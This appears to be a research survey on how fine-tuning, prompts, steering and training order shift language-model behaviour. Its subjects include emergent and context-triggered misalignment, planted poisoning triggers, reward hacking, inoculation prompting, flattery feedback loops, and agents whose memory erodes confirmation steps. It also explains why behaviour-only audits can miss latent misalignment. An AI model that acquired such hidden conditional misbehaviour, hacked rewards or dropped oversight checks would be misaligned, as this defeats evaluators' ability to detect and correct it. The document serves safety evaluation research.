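Qwen's internal activations changed more evenly than its answers. Kaplan measured how far they had moved in a direction associated with seeking power. The shift grew almost linearly with dose, reaching 20%, 49%, 71% and 94% of its full-dose size at doses of 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. An evaluator who tested Qwen only with reasoning on could have used this shift as a warning that something had changed.

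*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* found a similar early signal in GPT-4o. In training mixtures of 6,000 examples, mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples gave incorrect health advice, but with insecure code it did not appear until 75%. An internal feature linked to toxic characters became noticeably more active when either kind of data made up 5% of the mixture, while the rate of misaligned answers was still zero.

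These signals can also shift when the training data is harmless. Training Qwen on only correct medical advice did not make its behaviour worse, but it moved the model's power-seeking measurement about twice as far as adding harmful answers then did. An evaluator therefore needs a control model fine-tuned on harmless data to tell a harmful shift from an ordinary effect of fine-tuning.

### More explicit harm can have less effect

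Dose can be measured by how bad each example is as well as by the share of bad examples. One might expect more openly harmful data to cause more misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt compared four datasets they had rated by how explicit the harm was, adjusting all of the model's weights each time.

| Training data | Rated explicitness of harm | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
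| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Dangerous sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Misalignment peaked at a middle level of explicitness and then fell by more than two-thirds. But the four datasets cover different topics, so the sports advice may have had less effect because of its topic rather than because its harm is more obvious. Drake and Eberstadt also trained each model from only one random starting point. The table is good evidence against ranking datasets by how bad they look, but weak evidence that making a given dataset more explicit would reduce its effect.

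*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* ran a better test by keeping the topic the same. Within each of several fields, such as health, law and car maintenance, it compared models trained on subtly wrong answers with models trained on obviously wrong ones. The subtle errors led to slightly more misalignment on average. The scoring may explain part of this difference, because models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd or satirical answers, which the judge counted as incoherent rather than misaligned.

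Kaplan's results show that which training topic does more damage also depends on the model. Training on risky financial advice lowered Llama's rate of acceptable replies by 41 points, more than training on harmful medical advice did. It lowered Qwen's rate by 6 points with reasoning on, about half as much as the medical advice did.

### Mixtures that work only in certain contexts

Developers sometimes dilute flawed data with good data, which can make the problem harder to find. *Conditional misalignment* tested dilution with 6,000 recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe dishes without fish. None of the models trained on these mixtures gave misaligned answers to general questions.

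GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to questions that mentioned the sea, and did so more often as the share of poisonous recipes in its training data rose. With 20% poisonous recipes, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, and never when they said they were bored on a road trip.

Models trained on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations showed an even sharper contrast. The researchers asked each model the usual open-ended questions, then asked them again with a system prompt that requested the answer in a code template.

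| Model and prompt | 20% insecure code | 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no system prompt | below 0.4% | below 0.4% |
| GPT-4o, code template | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, no system prompt | below 2.1% | below 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1, code template | 31.2% | 43.3% |

With the code template, most of the effect had already appeared at 20%. A proportional forecast, drawn as a straight line from zero through GPT-4o's result at 20%, predicts that every answer would be misaligned at 90%. The actual share was a quarter, so the forecast is about four times too high. For Kaplan's model, a proportional forecast was less than half the true value.

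Without the template, GPT-4o appears to become misaligned only when insecure code makes up more than 90% of the training data, given that Betley and colleagues found about 20% misaligned answers after training on insecure code alone. Yet in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 75% insecure code was enough to cause mild misalignment without a special prompt. The difference may be that this study mixed the insecure code with secure code, which gives the model no obvious way to tell when to behave badly. Ordinary conversation is easy to tell apart from code, so a model trained on both can learn to limit its bad behaviour to prompts that resemble coding tasks.

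With the code template, the average rate rose with the dose, but on a question that offered to grant the model a wish, the rate peaked at a middle dose and then fell. This pattern probably wasn't chance, because the researchers trained six models at each of three doses and the confidence intervals for the peak and the low point didn't overlap.

### Number or share

In Kaplan's series, the number of harmful examples and their share of the data rise together. The 25% dose is 1,500 harmful answers out of 6,000 and the 50% dose is 3,000, so the results can't show which one matters. Souly and colleagues varied the two separately in pre-training and found that the number of planted documents mattered much more than their share.

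That finding may not carry over to data like Kaplan's. Ordinary text rarely contains the trigger phrase that Souly and colleagues used, so adding more ordinary text does little to make the model unlearn the response. Kaplan's correct answers respond to the same sort of question as the harmful ones and teach the model the opposite behaviour. The share of bad examples probably matters more when good examples counteract them like this. The 90 answers about Hitler fit the same explanation, since they made up only 2.9% of their dataset but were the only examples in an unusual format.

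A researcher could test whether the number or the share of harmful answers matters by keeping Kaplan's 1,500 harmful answers and adding correct ones until the harmful share fell from 25% to 5%. If only the number matters, the model's behaviour wouldn't change. The result would affect what developers should do with flawed data, because adding clean examples lowers the share of flawed ones but not their number, while deleting flawed examples lowers both.

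### Predicting the effect from distance

In many of these experiments, the effect was strongest on prompts that resembled the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that this makes emergent misalignment predictable before anyone trains the model. They run the original model on the training prompts, record its activations at the end of each one, and average them to find a central point. They then measure how far each test prompt is from that point:

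distance = 1 − cosine similarity

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two lists of numbers, and equals 1 when the directions are the same.

Li and colleagues tested this on 822 prompts that people had sent to chatbots, each of which could be answered in an evil way. An AI judge scored each of the fine-tuned model's answers from 0 to 100 for evil. They then sorted the prompts by distance, put them in groups of up to 20 and averaged the scores in each group. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73, so closer prompts generally got more evil answers. For the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

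The method is probably less accurate for a single prompt than this suggests, because averaging over groups removes much of the noise. Li and colleagues report the correlation for the model layer that gave the best result, though many other layers showed the same pattern. In three of the four datasets, closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more room for a harmful answer regardless of distance.

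Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes in wording. Adding a few random tokens to a question could greatly change the score, but the correlation between distance and score was only −0.06 to −0.12 in the three models tested. A more detailed measure, which uses the direction of the difference as well as its size, reached correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. But Li and colleagues needed scores from the fine-tuned model to fit that measure, so a developer couldn't use it before training.

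There is some evidence that closeness itself causes effects to spread. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes training a model to respond under a special prompt much as it does by default, then teaching it a new behaviour under that prompt. In all nine conditions, the new behaviour spread further beyond the prompt than it did in models trained without the first step.

An evaluator can use the distance between test prompts and the training data to decide which prompts to test first. After training on poisonous fish recipes, an evaluator using this measure would probably have started with questions about the sea. Distance doesn't predict how often a model will misbehave, because a rank correlation concerns only the order of the prompts. It also can't predict the effect of raising the share of harmful answers in an experiment like Kaplan's. Every model in that series trained on the same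 6,000 questions, and the main version of the measure uses only the questions, so each test prompt is equally far from the training data whether 0% or 100% of the answers are harmful.

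## Experiments that change prompts and run-time settings

An evaluator can try many versions of a prompt or run-time setting on one model within hours, whereas Kaplan had to train a separate model for every dose of harmful data. Rewording a prompt without changing its meaning usually has little effect on a recent model's average score. Behaviour can follow a steep S-curve as examples are added to a prompt, but it changes nearly linearly with the size of small adjustments to the model's internal activations.

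### Rewording that keeps the meaning

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation after a label. They tried ten formats on each of 53 tasks, and the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

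Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replied in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of this sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked which of the permitted answers the model gave the highest probability, and other researchers used programs that look for an answer in a fixed format. Both methods can mark a model wrong when it gives the right answer in unexpected words. Hua and colleagues instead had a second AI model compare each written answer with the correct one. For the model Gemma-2 on one set of science questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across 12 prompt wordings fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5.

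The reply is convincing about average scores, but individual answers were less stable. People checked the answers to 300 questions under all 12 wordings. The model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions. This fell to 52% on the hardest science test, so at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right on almost half of those questions.

### Averages and individual answers

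Suppose rewording a prompt changes ten of 100 answers from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right. A fifth of the answers have changed, but the average score is the same. An evaluator who wants to know whether a system has become worse needs the change in the average score, while someone relying on a single answer also needs to know how often individual answers change.

This distinction explains why two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much wording matters. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, attribute about half of the variance in most open models' results to changes in the prompt, and more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They split the variance like this:

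total variance = variance between questions + average variance within each question

The second part counts every answer that flips, in either direction. The count includes flips that happen by chance, because each version of a prompt was run only once.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured how much prompt wording adds to the uncertainty in an average score, where changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, wording accounted for only 2.7% of that uncertainty. Average accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings.

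*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports a similarly small shift in a test of behaviour. An AI model rewrote 285 questions about whether to protect a living being or an object first, and two other models rejected any rewrite that changed the meaning. On the remaining 262 questions, none of the four models tested showed a statistically reliable change in average behaviour.

### The judge's instructions

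AI judges work well when there is a correct answer to compare with, but there is no answer key for whether a reply is harmful. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 label the same replies as harmful or safe under twelve versions of its instructions, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies labelled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. For GPT-4.1's replies, the share varied by only about 2 percentage points.

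Most of the variation came from requests for copyrighted text, where people could reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase is harmful. Using the same judge instructions before and after an intervention makes the comparison more reliable, but if the intervention produces more borderline replies, the measured effect will still depend on how the judge is instructed to treat them.

Using several judges also helps. In a safety test with three judges, Messing found that rewording their instructions had almost no effect on average, although the effect varied by judge.

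### Does an effect survive rewording?

An evaluator who adds a sentence to a prompt changes both its meaning and its exact words. Testing several wordings of each version helps separate their effects. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested five ways of pressing a model to abandon a correct answer, using four wordings of each. The standard deviation between the kinds of pressure was 2.1 times that between wordings, measured in log-odds.

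Success rates still varied widely between wordings, from 47% to 68% for one kind of pressure. The standard deviation between wordings was 0.45 units of log-odds. A shift of one standard deviation changes an average rate of 60% to 49% or 70%, but changes an average of 5% only to about 3% or 8%. Variation that looks harmless when a behaviour is rare can therefore become a problem once the behaviour is common.

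Rewording a prompt seems to change the size of an effect more than its direction. *AfriSyCo* (2026) measured how much more often models chose an answer when the prompt asserted that it was right. The increase was 42.5, 28.5 or 20.1 percentage points, depending on which of three families of wording was used. Forecasts for a larger dose would therefore differ about twofold depending on which family the evaluator extrapolated from. In a separate test in Twi, a language spoken in Ghana, Qwen3-8B chose the endorsed answer 70.8% of the time with the original wording and 4.2% with a paraphrase.

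Sometimes the original wording is itself unusual. In *AlienBench* (2026), a test of how original models' outputs are, one model averaged 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five rewordings. The standard prompt would score lowest of the six by chance about one time in six, so this isn't strong evidence of a real shift, but it is a good reason not to assume that the first prompt someone writes is typical.

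### Typos and combined changes

Romanou and colleagues varied the number of small errors in prompts for two open models, Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen3-32B. Accuracy fell fairly steadily as they added typos. Extra spaces and blank lines had little effect, however many were added, while extra quotation marks caused sharper falls when there were more of them. An evaluator who tested only one extra quotation mark could easily have concluded that quotation marks were as harmless as spaces.

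They also applied pairs of changes to Qwen3-8B. Some pairs lowered accuracy by as much as 45%, far more than either change did alone, and few pairs cancelled out. Reversing the order of the two changes could substantially alter the result. Adding up the separate effects can't predict this difference, because the total is the same in either order.

Step-by-step reasoning offered little protection against typos and similar errors. It made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate overall, but the average loss from these errors fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. In Kaplan's study, by contrast, reasoning hid most of the effect of harmful training data at many doses.

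### How many examples does it take?

The number of examples in a prompt is easy to vary and measure. Bigelow and colleagues combined persona examples with activation steering in Llama-3.1-8B and derived a formula for the S-curve they found. Activation steering shifts a model's activations by adding a fixed vector, which they calculated by subtracting the model's average activations on one set of prompts from its average on a contrasting set. Multiplying the vector by a larger number, m, shifts the activations further.

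The formula comes from Bayes' rule, which adds the log-odds of a hypothesis before seeing any evidence to the weight of that evidence. The hypothesis here is that the persona is the one to imitate. Steering changes the starting log-odds, and each example adds evidence:

log-odds of a persona answer = b + a·m + γ·N^(1−α)

N is the number of examples, and b is the starting log-odds without steering. The constants a and γ set how strongly steering and examples count, respectively. If α is zero, every example counts equally, and if α is larger, each further example counts for less than the one before.

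The table uses invented values of b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5. In the last column, steering adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Rate without steering | Rate with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 9 | −3 | 4.7% | 27% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | +2 | 88% | 98% |

The same change in log-odds again has very different effects in percentage points. The steering adds less than 2 points with no examples but 38 with 16 examples.

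The behaviour changes most rapidly around a rate of 50%, where the log-odds are zero. Setting the formula to zero and solving for N gives the number of examples needed to reach that point:

N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With the invented values, this is 6² = 36 examples without steering and 4² = 16 with it. Anyone who knows the constants can therefore predict where the rapid change will occur without testing that dose.

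Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula by estimating its constants from the results at some steering strengths and predicting the results at others. Across five personas, the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities averaged 0.98, and the correlation for the crossover points was 0.97.

These results are impressive, but they don't show that someone who has seen only the flat beginning of a curve can predict the crossover. Bigelow and colleagues estimated the constants from data covering the full range of example counts, which could include crossovers at other steering strengths. They could also read the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" directly. An evaluator who can only count answers would struggle to tell 0.2% from 1.8% without hundreds of samples, and small errors in those estimates would move the predicted crossover a long way.

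The formula stopped working when the steering was too strong, and steering had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct.

### Peer pressure on a recent model

Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable model, can respond just as abruptly. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch tested whether people would repeat a wrong answer after hearing a group give it. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) adapts his test to questions with a preferred word and a rival. Without group pressure, Opus 5.5 almost never chose the rival. The table shows how much more often it chose the rival, in percentage points, as the group grew.

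| Preferred word and rival | Group of 1 | Group of 2 | Group of 5 | Group of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dread, unease | 33 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| dread, anxiety | 5 | 62 | 96 | 99 |
| wanton, senseless | 4 | 37 | 84 | 97 |
| wanton, relentless | 0 | 4 | 66 | 93 |
| wanton, ruthless | 0 | 0 | 5 | 39 |
| wanton, limited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For "senseless", multiplying the effect of one group member by ten predicts a rise of 40 points, less than half of the actual 97. For "relentless", it predicts no change, but the model switched almost every time. The thresholds differ between questions. At a group size of two, the rise ranges from zero to 99 points, so an average over these questions would rise much more gradually than most of the individual curves.

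### Forecasting the side effects of steering

Straight-line prediction has had some success with steering. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues studied 67 behaviours, such as showing empathy, refusing risky requests and giving short answers, in three open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They steered each model towards about 50 of these behaviours, one at a time and at five strengths. An AI judge scored every reply for all 67 behaviours, mostly on a 1-to-4 scale. In a third to a half of the pairs they tested, steering towards one behaviour had a statistically significant side effect on the other.

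Most of the response curves were close to straight. A statistical test detected curvature in 12% to 23% of cases, when chance alone would give about 5%, and fitting a curve instead of a line typically raised R² by only 0.06 to 0.075. But Ong and colleagues kept the steering weak enough for the text to stay coherent, so these results don't apply to stronger steering.

They then tried to forecast the side effects without steering the model at all. They collected between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary replies from each model and recorded its activations at the layer where they would add the steering vector and at a later layer. From these they learned two things:

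- a linear map, W, that predicts the later activations from the earlier ones
- a linear probe, r, for each behaviour, which predicts the judge's score from the later activations

If v is the steering vector, W·v is the push that should arrive at the later layer. The forecast for a behaviour is how far this push points in the direction of its probe:

predicted side effect = r·(W·v)

Doubling v doubles the forecast, and the forecast for two steering vectors together is the sum of their separate forecasts. The method therefore assumes that steering effects are proportional and additive, although Ong and colleagues didn't test combinations of vectors.

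The method was moderately good at predicting whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. In the tenth of cases where it predicted the largest effects, it was right 68% to 78% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. A simpler method, which measures the angle between two steering vectors, was right 66% to 75% of the time on the tenth of cases it ranked highest, and the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

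Another weakness of the simpler check is that it always gives the same result whichever of the two behaviours someone steers. In one model, steering towards thoroughness made replies more open about uncertainty, but steering towards openness about uncertainty made them less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

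Predicting the size of the effects was harder. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39 for behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, and 0.16 to 0.30 for all 67 behaviours. When the method picked the five behaviours that a steering vector would affect most, only a quarter to a third of its picks were among the most affected tenth. Picking the behaviours that had changed most under other steering vectors raised this to 42% to 54%, but that requires steering the model many times first.

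The linear map doesn't seem to be the main source of error, because the rank correlation was only 0.27 to 0.45 even when Ong and colleagues steered the models and gave the probes the real change in activations. The probes had learned to recognise behaviours in ordinary text and were less reliable at measuring the effects of steering.

### One sentence in the training prompts

Developers can also change what a model learns by using a prompt during training and removing it afterwards. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that one sentence in the training prompts changed how a model generalised from reward hacking, which is getting a high score by exploiting flaws in how a task is marked. This technique is called inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour.

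The first of two 2025 papers titled *Inoculation Prompting* trained models on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as malicious and evil. Training on insecure code without that prompt can cause emergent misalignment, but the models trained with it showed none when tested with no system prompt or with one asking them to be helpful, honest and harmless.

The likely reason is that training changes a model only as far as its replies differ from the ones that training rewards. Suppose a model's replies score 30 out of 100 for some bad trait, and training rewards replies that score 80. Training has to raise the score by 50 points, and much of that increase may carry over to other prompts. If the training prompt already raises the score to 75, training has to add only 5 points. Similarly, a model with permission to exploit a flawed test can do so by following instructions,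 so training is less likely to strengthen a general tendency to cheat.

The second paper, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), tested this explanation by rewarding replies that were both playful and brief. Asking for brevity during training produced a model almost as playful as one trained normally, but it picked up almost none of the brevity. The effect of training on a trait could be predicted from how strongly the prompt brought out that trait beforehand. In one case, the prompt brought out more of the trait than training rewarded, and training then reduced the trait, as the explanation implied.

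A developer can test the wording of a prompt before paying for the training run. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found that prompts meant to bring out emergent misalignment often failed to do so, possibly because the original model refused to follow them. The paper tested ten rewordings and kept the most effective, which told the model to act as a villainous advisor.

Inoculation doesn't erase what the model has learned. Telling the insecure-code models that they were evil easily brought the misalignment back. Telling them that they wrote insecure code, or even secure code, also brought it back to some degree.

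### From one model version to the next

Because prompts are quick and inexpensive to vary, evaluators can often measure a whole response curve instead of extrapolating from one end. Romanou and colleagues needed only 5 to 15 minutes on a single chip for each test of an open model, and Sclar and colleagues tested 320 formats on GPT-3.5 for less than $10 per task.

A curve measured on one model may not hold for its successor, though. Sclar and colleagues found that formats that worked well for one model often worked badly for another. *CombEval* (2026) gave models pairs of equivalent counting problems and gave credit only for solving both versions. GPT-5.1 did noticeably worse on this score than on single problems, but for the newer GPT-5.5 the drop was only 0.76%. Newer models may well be less sensitive to wording, but Opus 5.5's response to group pressure shows that a recent model can still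 have very steep curves. An evaluator who relies on a known threshold should measure it again when the model changes, which usually takes little work for a prompt.

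## Studies that follow a change over time

A before-and-after comparison usually describes a system soon after a change, and its result can be misleading over time in three ways. First, a small change can grow through feedback if the system's outputs become its later inputs. Second, making change A and then change B can give a different result from making B first. Third, undoing a change may not restore the original behaviour, or may restore only the part that a test can detect.

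### When a small shift grows

Suppose an intervention raises a model's rate of flattering replies from 1% to 2%, and the developer then trains the next version partly on those replies. The gain is the shift after a round of training divided by the shift before it. If the gain is the same in every round, the 1-point shift becomes gainⁿ points after n rounds.

| Rounds | Gain of 0.9 | Gain of 1.0 | Gain of 1.1 |
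|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 1 | 6.7 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 1 | 45 |

After one round, the rate has gone from 2.0% to either 1.9%, for a shift that dies out, or 2.1%, for one that takes over. An evaluator would need around 300,000 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small.

Varying the dose wouldn't reveal the problem either. Doubling the first shift doubles the shift in every later round, at least until the rate nears its ceiling, so the response is proportional to the dose even while it grows exponentially over time.

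A gain below one is reassuring only if the push happens once. If something adds a new 1-point push every round, the total approaches 1/(1 − gain), which is 10 points for a gain of 0.9.

### Training on a model's own outputs

The best-studied feedback loop is training each new model on text or images generated by the previous one. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) showed that the outcome depends on whether the generated data replace the original data or are added to them.

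They proved this for linear regression, of which the simplest case is estimating an average. Suppose the first model estimates an average from a batch of real data, with an expected squared error of V. It then generates a batch of the same size, scattered around its estimate, for the next model to learn from.

If each new batch replaces the last, every generation adds a fresh error of V, so the error after n generations is nV. If the batches accumulate, generation n learns from n batches, and only the newest brings new noise. That batch is 1/n of the data, so it shifts the estimate by 1/n of its own error and adds V/n² to the expected squared error. The total is

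V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds V × π²/6, or about 1.64V.

A larger dataset isn't enough by itself to limit the error. If the developer discards the old data each time but generates n batches at generation n instead of one, that generation adds V/n to the error. The total error then grows slowly, but without limit.

| Generation | Replace | Replace with ever more data | Accumulate |
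|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00V | 1.00V | 1.00V |
| 10 | 10.00V | 2.93V | 1.55V |
| 100 | 100.00V | 5.19V | 1.63V |

Small language models behaved as the theory predicts. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Error on test stories rose over the generations when new data replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories, so even the first generation learned from synthetic text. In a model that generates pictures of faces, accumulating data only slowed the decline, and later generations seemed to lose details such as glasses.

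A bounded error can still be large. In the example, it is 1.63V, whereas 100 batches of real data would give an error of V/100. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also argues that accumulating synthetic data can leave a model worse than one trained purely on real data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is consistent with the bound, which rules out endless deterioration but doesn't guarantee improvement.

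*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) suggests that long-term stability may require fresh real data in every round of training. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-2 collapsed when trained only on synthetic documents, but kept improving when it also got a fixed number of new real documents each round, even though the synthetic share kept rising.

Outside checking is another option. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) uses a strong, verified labeller to answer the generated questions and fine-tunes the same base model afresh each time, so errors in one model's answers can't pass directly to the next. When a habit spreads between model versions, as the word "goblin" did in OpenAI's models, one possible explanation is that later models were trained on earlier models' answers.

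### Feedback without training

A model's outputs can also affect its later behaviour through its context or stored notes. In 2024, Pan and colleagues described how an agent that rewrites its own social media posts to attract more engagement can make them more toxic. *Agent Drift* (2026) gives a more mundane example, in which one needlessly long reply sets a precedent for more long replies.

Memory can carry such effects into later sessions. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) follows an agent through 24 rounds of ordinary office requests. In round 4, the user asked it to handle similar operations directly in future, and in round 21, to give recommendations with less hedging. The agent wrote preferences like these into its long-term memory, and as they accumulated, it asked for confirmation less often. No single message caused the harm, so testing each message in a fresh session would probably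 have missed it.

Long sessions can change behaviour even without feedback. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that the tone and self-descriptions of some models drifted after long coding sessions, compared with the same models given filler text. Compacting the earlier conversation didn't reliably undo the drift. But in the main comparison, models read another model's transcript, so it shows the effect of a long context, not of a model's reaction to its own replies.

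An average over a conversation can hide changes like these. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations in which an AI model played a user with delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In the ordinary chat interface, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall. But ChatGPT-4o did so most often at turn 4 and less and less after that, while ChatGPT-5 did so more often as the conversation went on, presumably when a user in trouble needs it most.

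### When a change alters the data that follow

Influence functions rely on the rest of the training data staying fixed when one example is removed. This assumption fails for a model that learns from its own conversations, because removing an example changes the conversations the model has next. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (April 2026), Rege works out what can still be estimated.

In an invented example, a chatbot flatters users in 10% of its replies, and one batch of training raises this to 20%. It then gives 100 replies, 20 of them flattering. Users approve of all 20, and training on each approved reply adds one percentage point to the flattery rate, raising it from 20% to 40%.

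To measure the effect of the first batch, a developer might remove it and retrain on the saved conversations. The log still contains 20 flattering replies, so the rate rises from 10% to 30% instead of 40%, and the batch appears to have added 10 points. But without that batch, the chatbot would have given only 10 flattering replies, and the rate would have ended at 20%. The batch actually added 20 points, half of them by changing the later data.

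Rege calls the first calculation replay and the second conditional intervention, and proves that replay cannot in general determine the result of conditional intervention, even when we know how likely every possible log was and how the altered learner would have responded to each. This is because the log records how users treat a chatbot that flatters 20% of the time, and two groups of users could treat that chatbot identically but treat a less flattering one differently. In one of Rege's examples, replay even gets the sign wrong.

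As an exception, the developer can reweight the log when the learner affects later data only through its choice of actions, the probabilities of those choices are known, and the original learner had some chance of making every relevant choice. In the example, each flattering reply counts for 10/20, or 0.5, and each ordinary reply for 90/80, or 1.125, so the 20 flattering replies correctly count as 10. Reweighting stops working if flattery also changes what users ask or which users stay, unless the developer knows how flattery affects them.

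### Why order matters

The theory of small changes explains why order effects are easy to overlook. Suppose training takes one small step of size η on dataset A and then one on dataset B. Each step moves the parameters by −η times the gradient, g, but the second step uses the gradient at the point that the first one reached. To second order, the total movement is

A then B: −η(g_A + g_B) + η²·H_B·g_A

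B then A: −η(g_A + g_B) + η²·H_A·g_B

where H is each dataset's Hessian. The first-order parts are identical, so a straight-line prediction misses the difference, η²(H_B·g_A − H_A·g_B), which is tiny for one pair of steps but can build up over thousands. *Commutator Memory* (2026) describes such a component in language models' weights, and swapping the order of the two datasets reverses its sign.

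In one experiment in *A helps B while B hurts A*, Siboni and Rostami (2026) found that training order had a large effect. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on definitions and on critiques of research methods, using the same examples in both orders, then tested it on questions that require combining two pieces of evidence. Accuracy with the definitions last was 9.6 points higher than with the critiques last, and 7.8 points higher than with the two sets shuffled together.

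They had recorded their predictions before these runs, using an additive formula with one coefficient for each type of training data. The formula predicted the results of untested mixtures well, with less than half the error of assuming that the mixture made no difference. They used it to predict that training on the more helpful type last would give better results. This held for one of the five pairs of data types in the main test, at three model sizes. For another pair, training on the more helpful type last gave results 5.5 points worse. They couldn't tell for the other three pairs, with only three runs per order. An additive formula can evidently be a good guide to which data to include but a poor guide to the order in which to train on it.

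The order of training data also matters in pre-training. In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026), models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters ended up worse at predicting English when they were trained first on material such as code, mathematics or other languages.

Returning a setting to its old value may not restore a model's earlier behaviour. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied β, a setting that controls how strongly training on people's preferences keeps a model near its starting point. Models trained at 0.02 and then at 0.01 did worse on logic than those trained only at 0.01. The paper attributes this to the sequence of settings, but the first group also trained for twice as many steps. Training another group at 0.01 for the same total number of steps would show whether the extra training was responsible.

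### Training a model to misbehave and back

Training on 200 benign examples can suppress emergent misalignment, which suggests that developers can undo it with little data. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, July 2026) at first seemed to confirm this. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Misalignment rose quickly in the first phase, fell sharply within 40 safe examples, and stayed low during the second round of risky advice, as if the safe training had protected the model against it.

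The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, most of the sudden recovery disappeared. Risky advice could then misalign the model again. The study therefore supports the idea that training can move a model in both directions, but it does not show that a few dozen examples are enough to realign it. The change was not smooth inside the model either, because the direction of the weight updates swung back and forth in every phase.

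A model can also return to its old behaviour and still respond differently to further training. In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) trained models towards a behaviour, reversed the training until the score was close to its starting value, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first phase had lasted, the faster the behaviour came back. This happened with safety training, emergent misalignment and the tone of film reviews. They attribute this to how the model distributes probability among the particular answers that show the behaviour, which the behaviour's overall rate does not capture. Two models with the same rate can differ in that distribution and so respond to the same training at different speeds.

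An evaluator who checked only the misalignment rate would have concluded that these models were restored, but a few training steps on bad data could misalign them again. Huang and colleagues therefore advise against auditing alignment by behaviour alone.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) describes editing models' weights to change their behaviour and then fine-tuning the models. Fine-tuning could weaken the new behaviour, but across 20 runs it never reversed more than 0.79% of the edit to the weights.

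Visible traces of earlier training can also remain. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put Llama 3.1 through five rounds of misalignment and realignment. Each round of misalignment produced a less unsafe model than the last, and each round of realignment a less safe one. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff, 2026), realignment returned the full GPT-4.1 close to its original level of harmfulness. Its two smaller versions often stayed more harmful, even after they had gone back to rating themselves as fairly harmless.

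Recovery doesn't show that the corrective data taught the model anything good. In *Emergent Misalignment and Realignment*, Tennant, Timm and colleagues reduced misalignment by training on positive writing about AI, but a reader objected that any unrelated text might have made the model forget its bad training. The objection is reasonable, because Huang and colleagues found that general instruction data with no particular connection to safety was enough to weaken safety training. A realignment study therefore needs a comparison group trained on neutral text.

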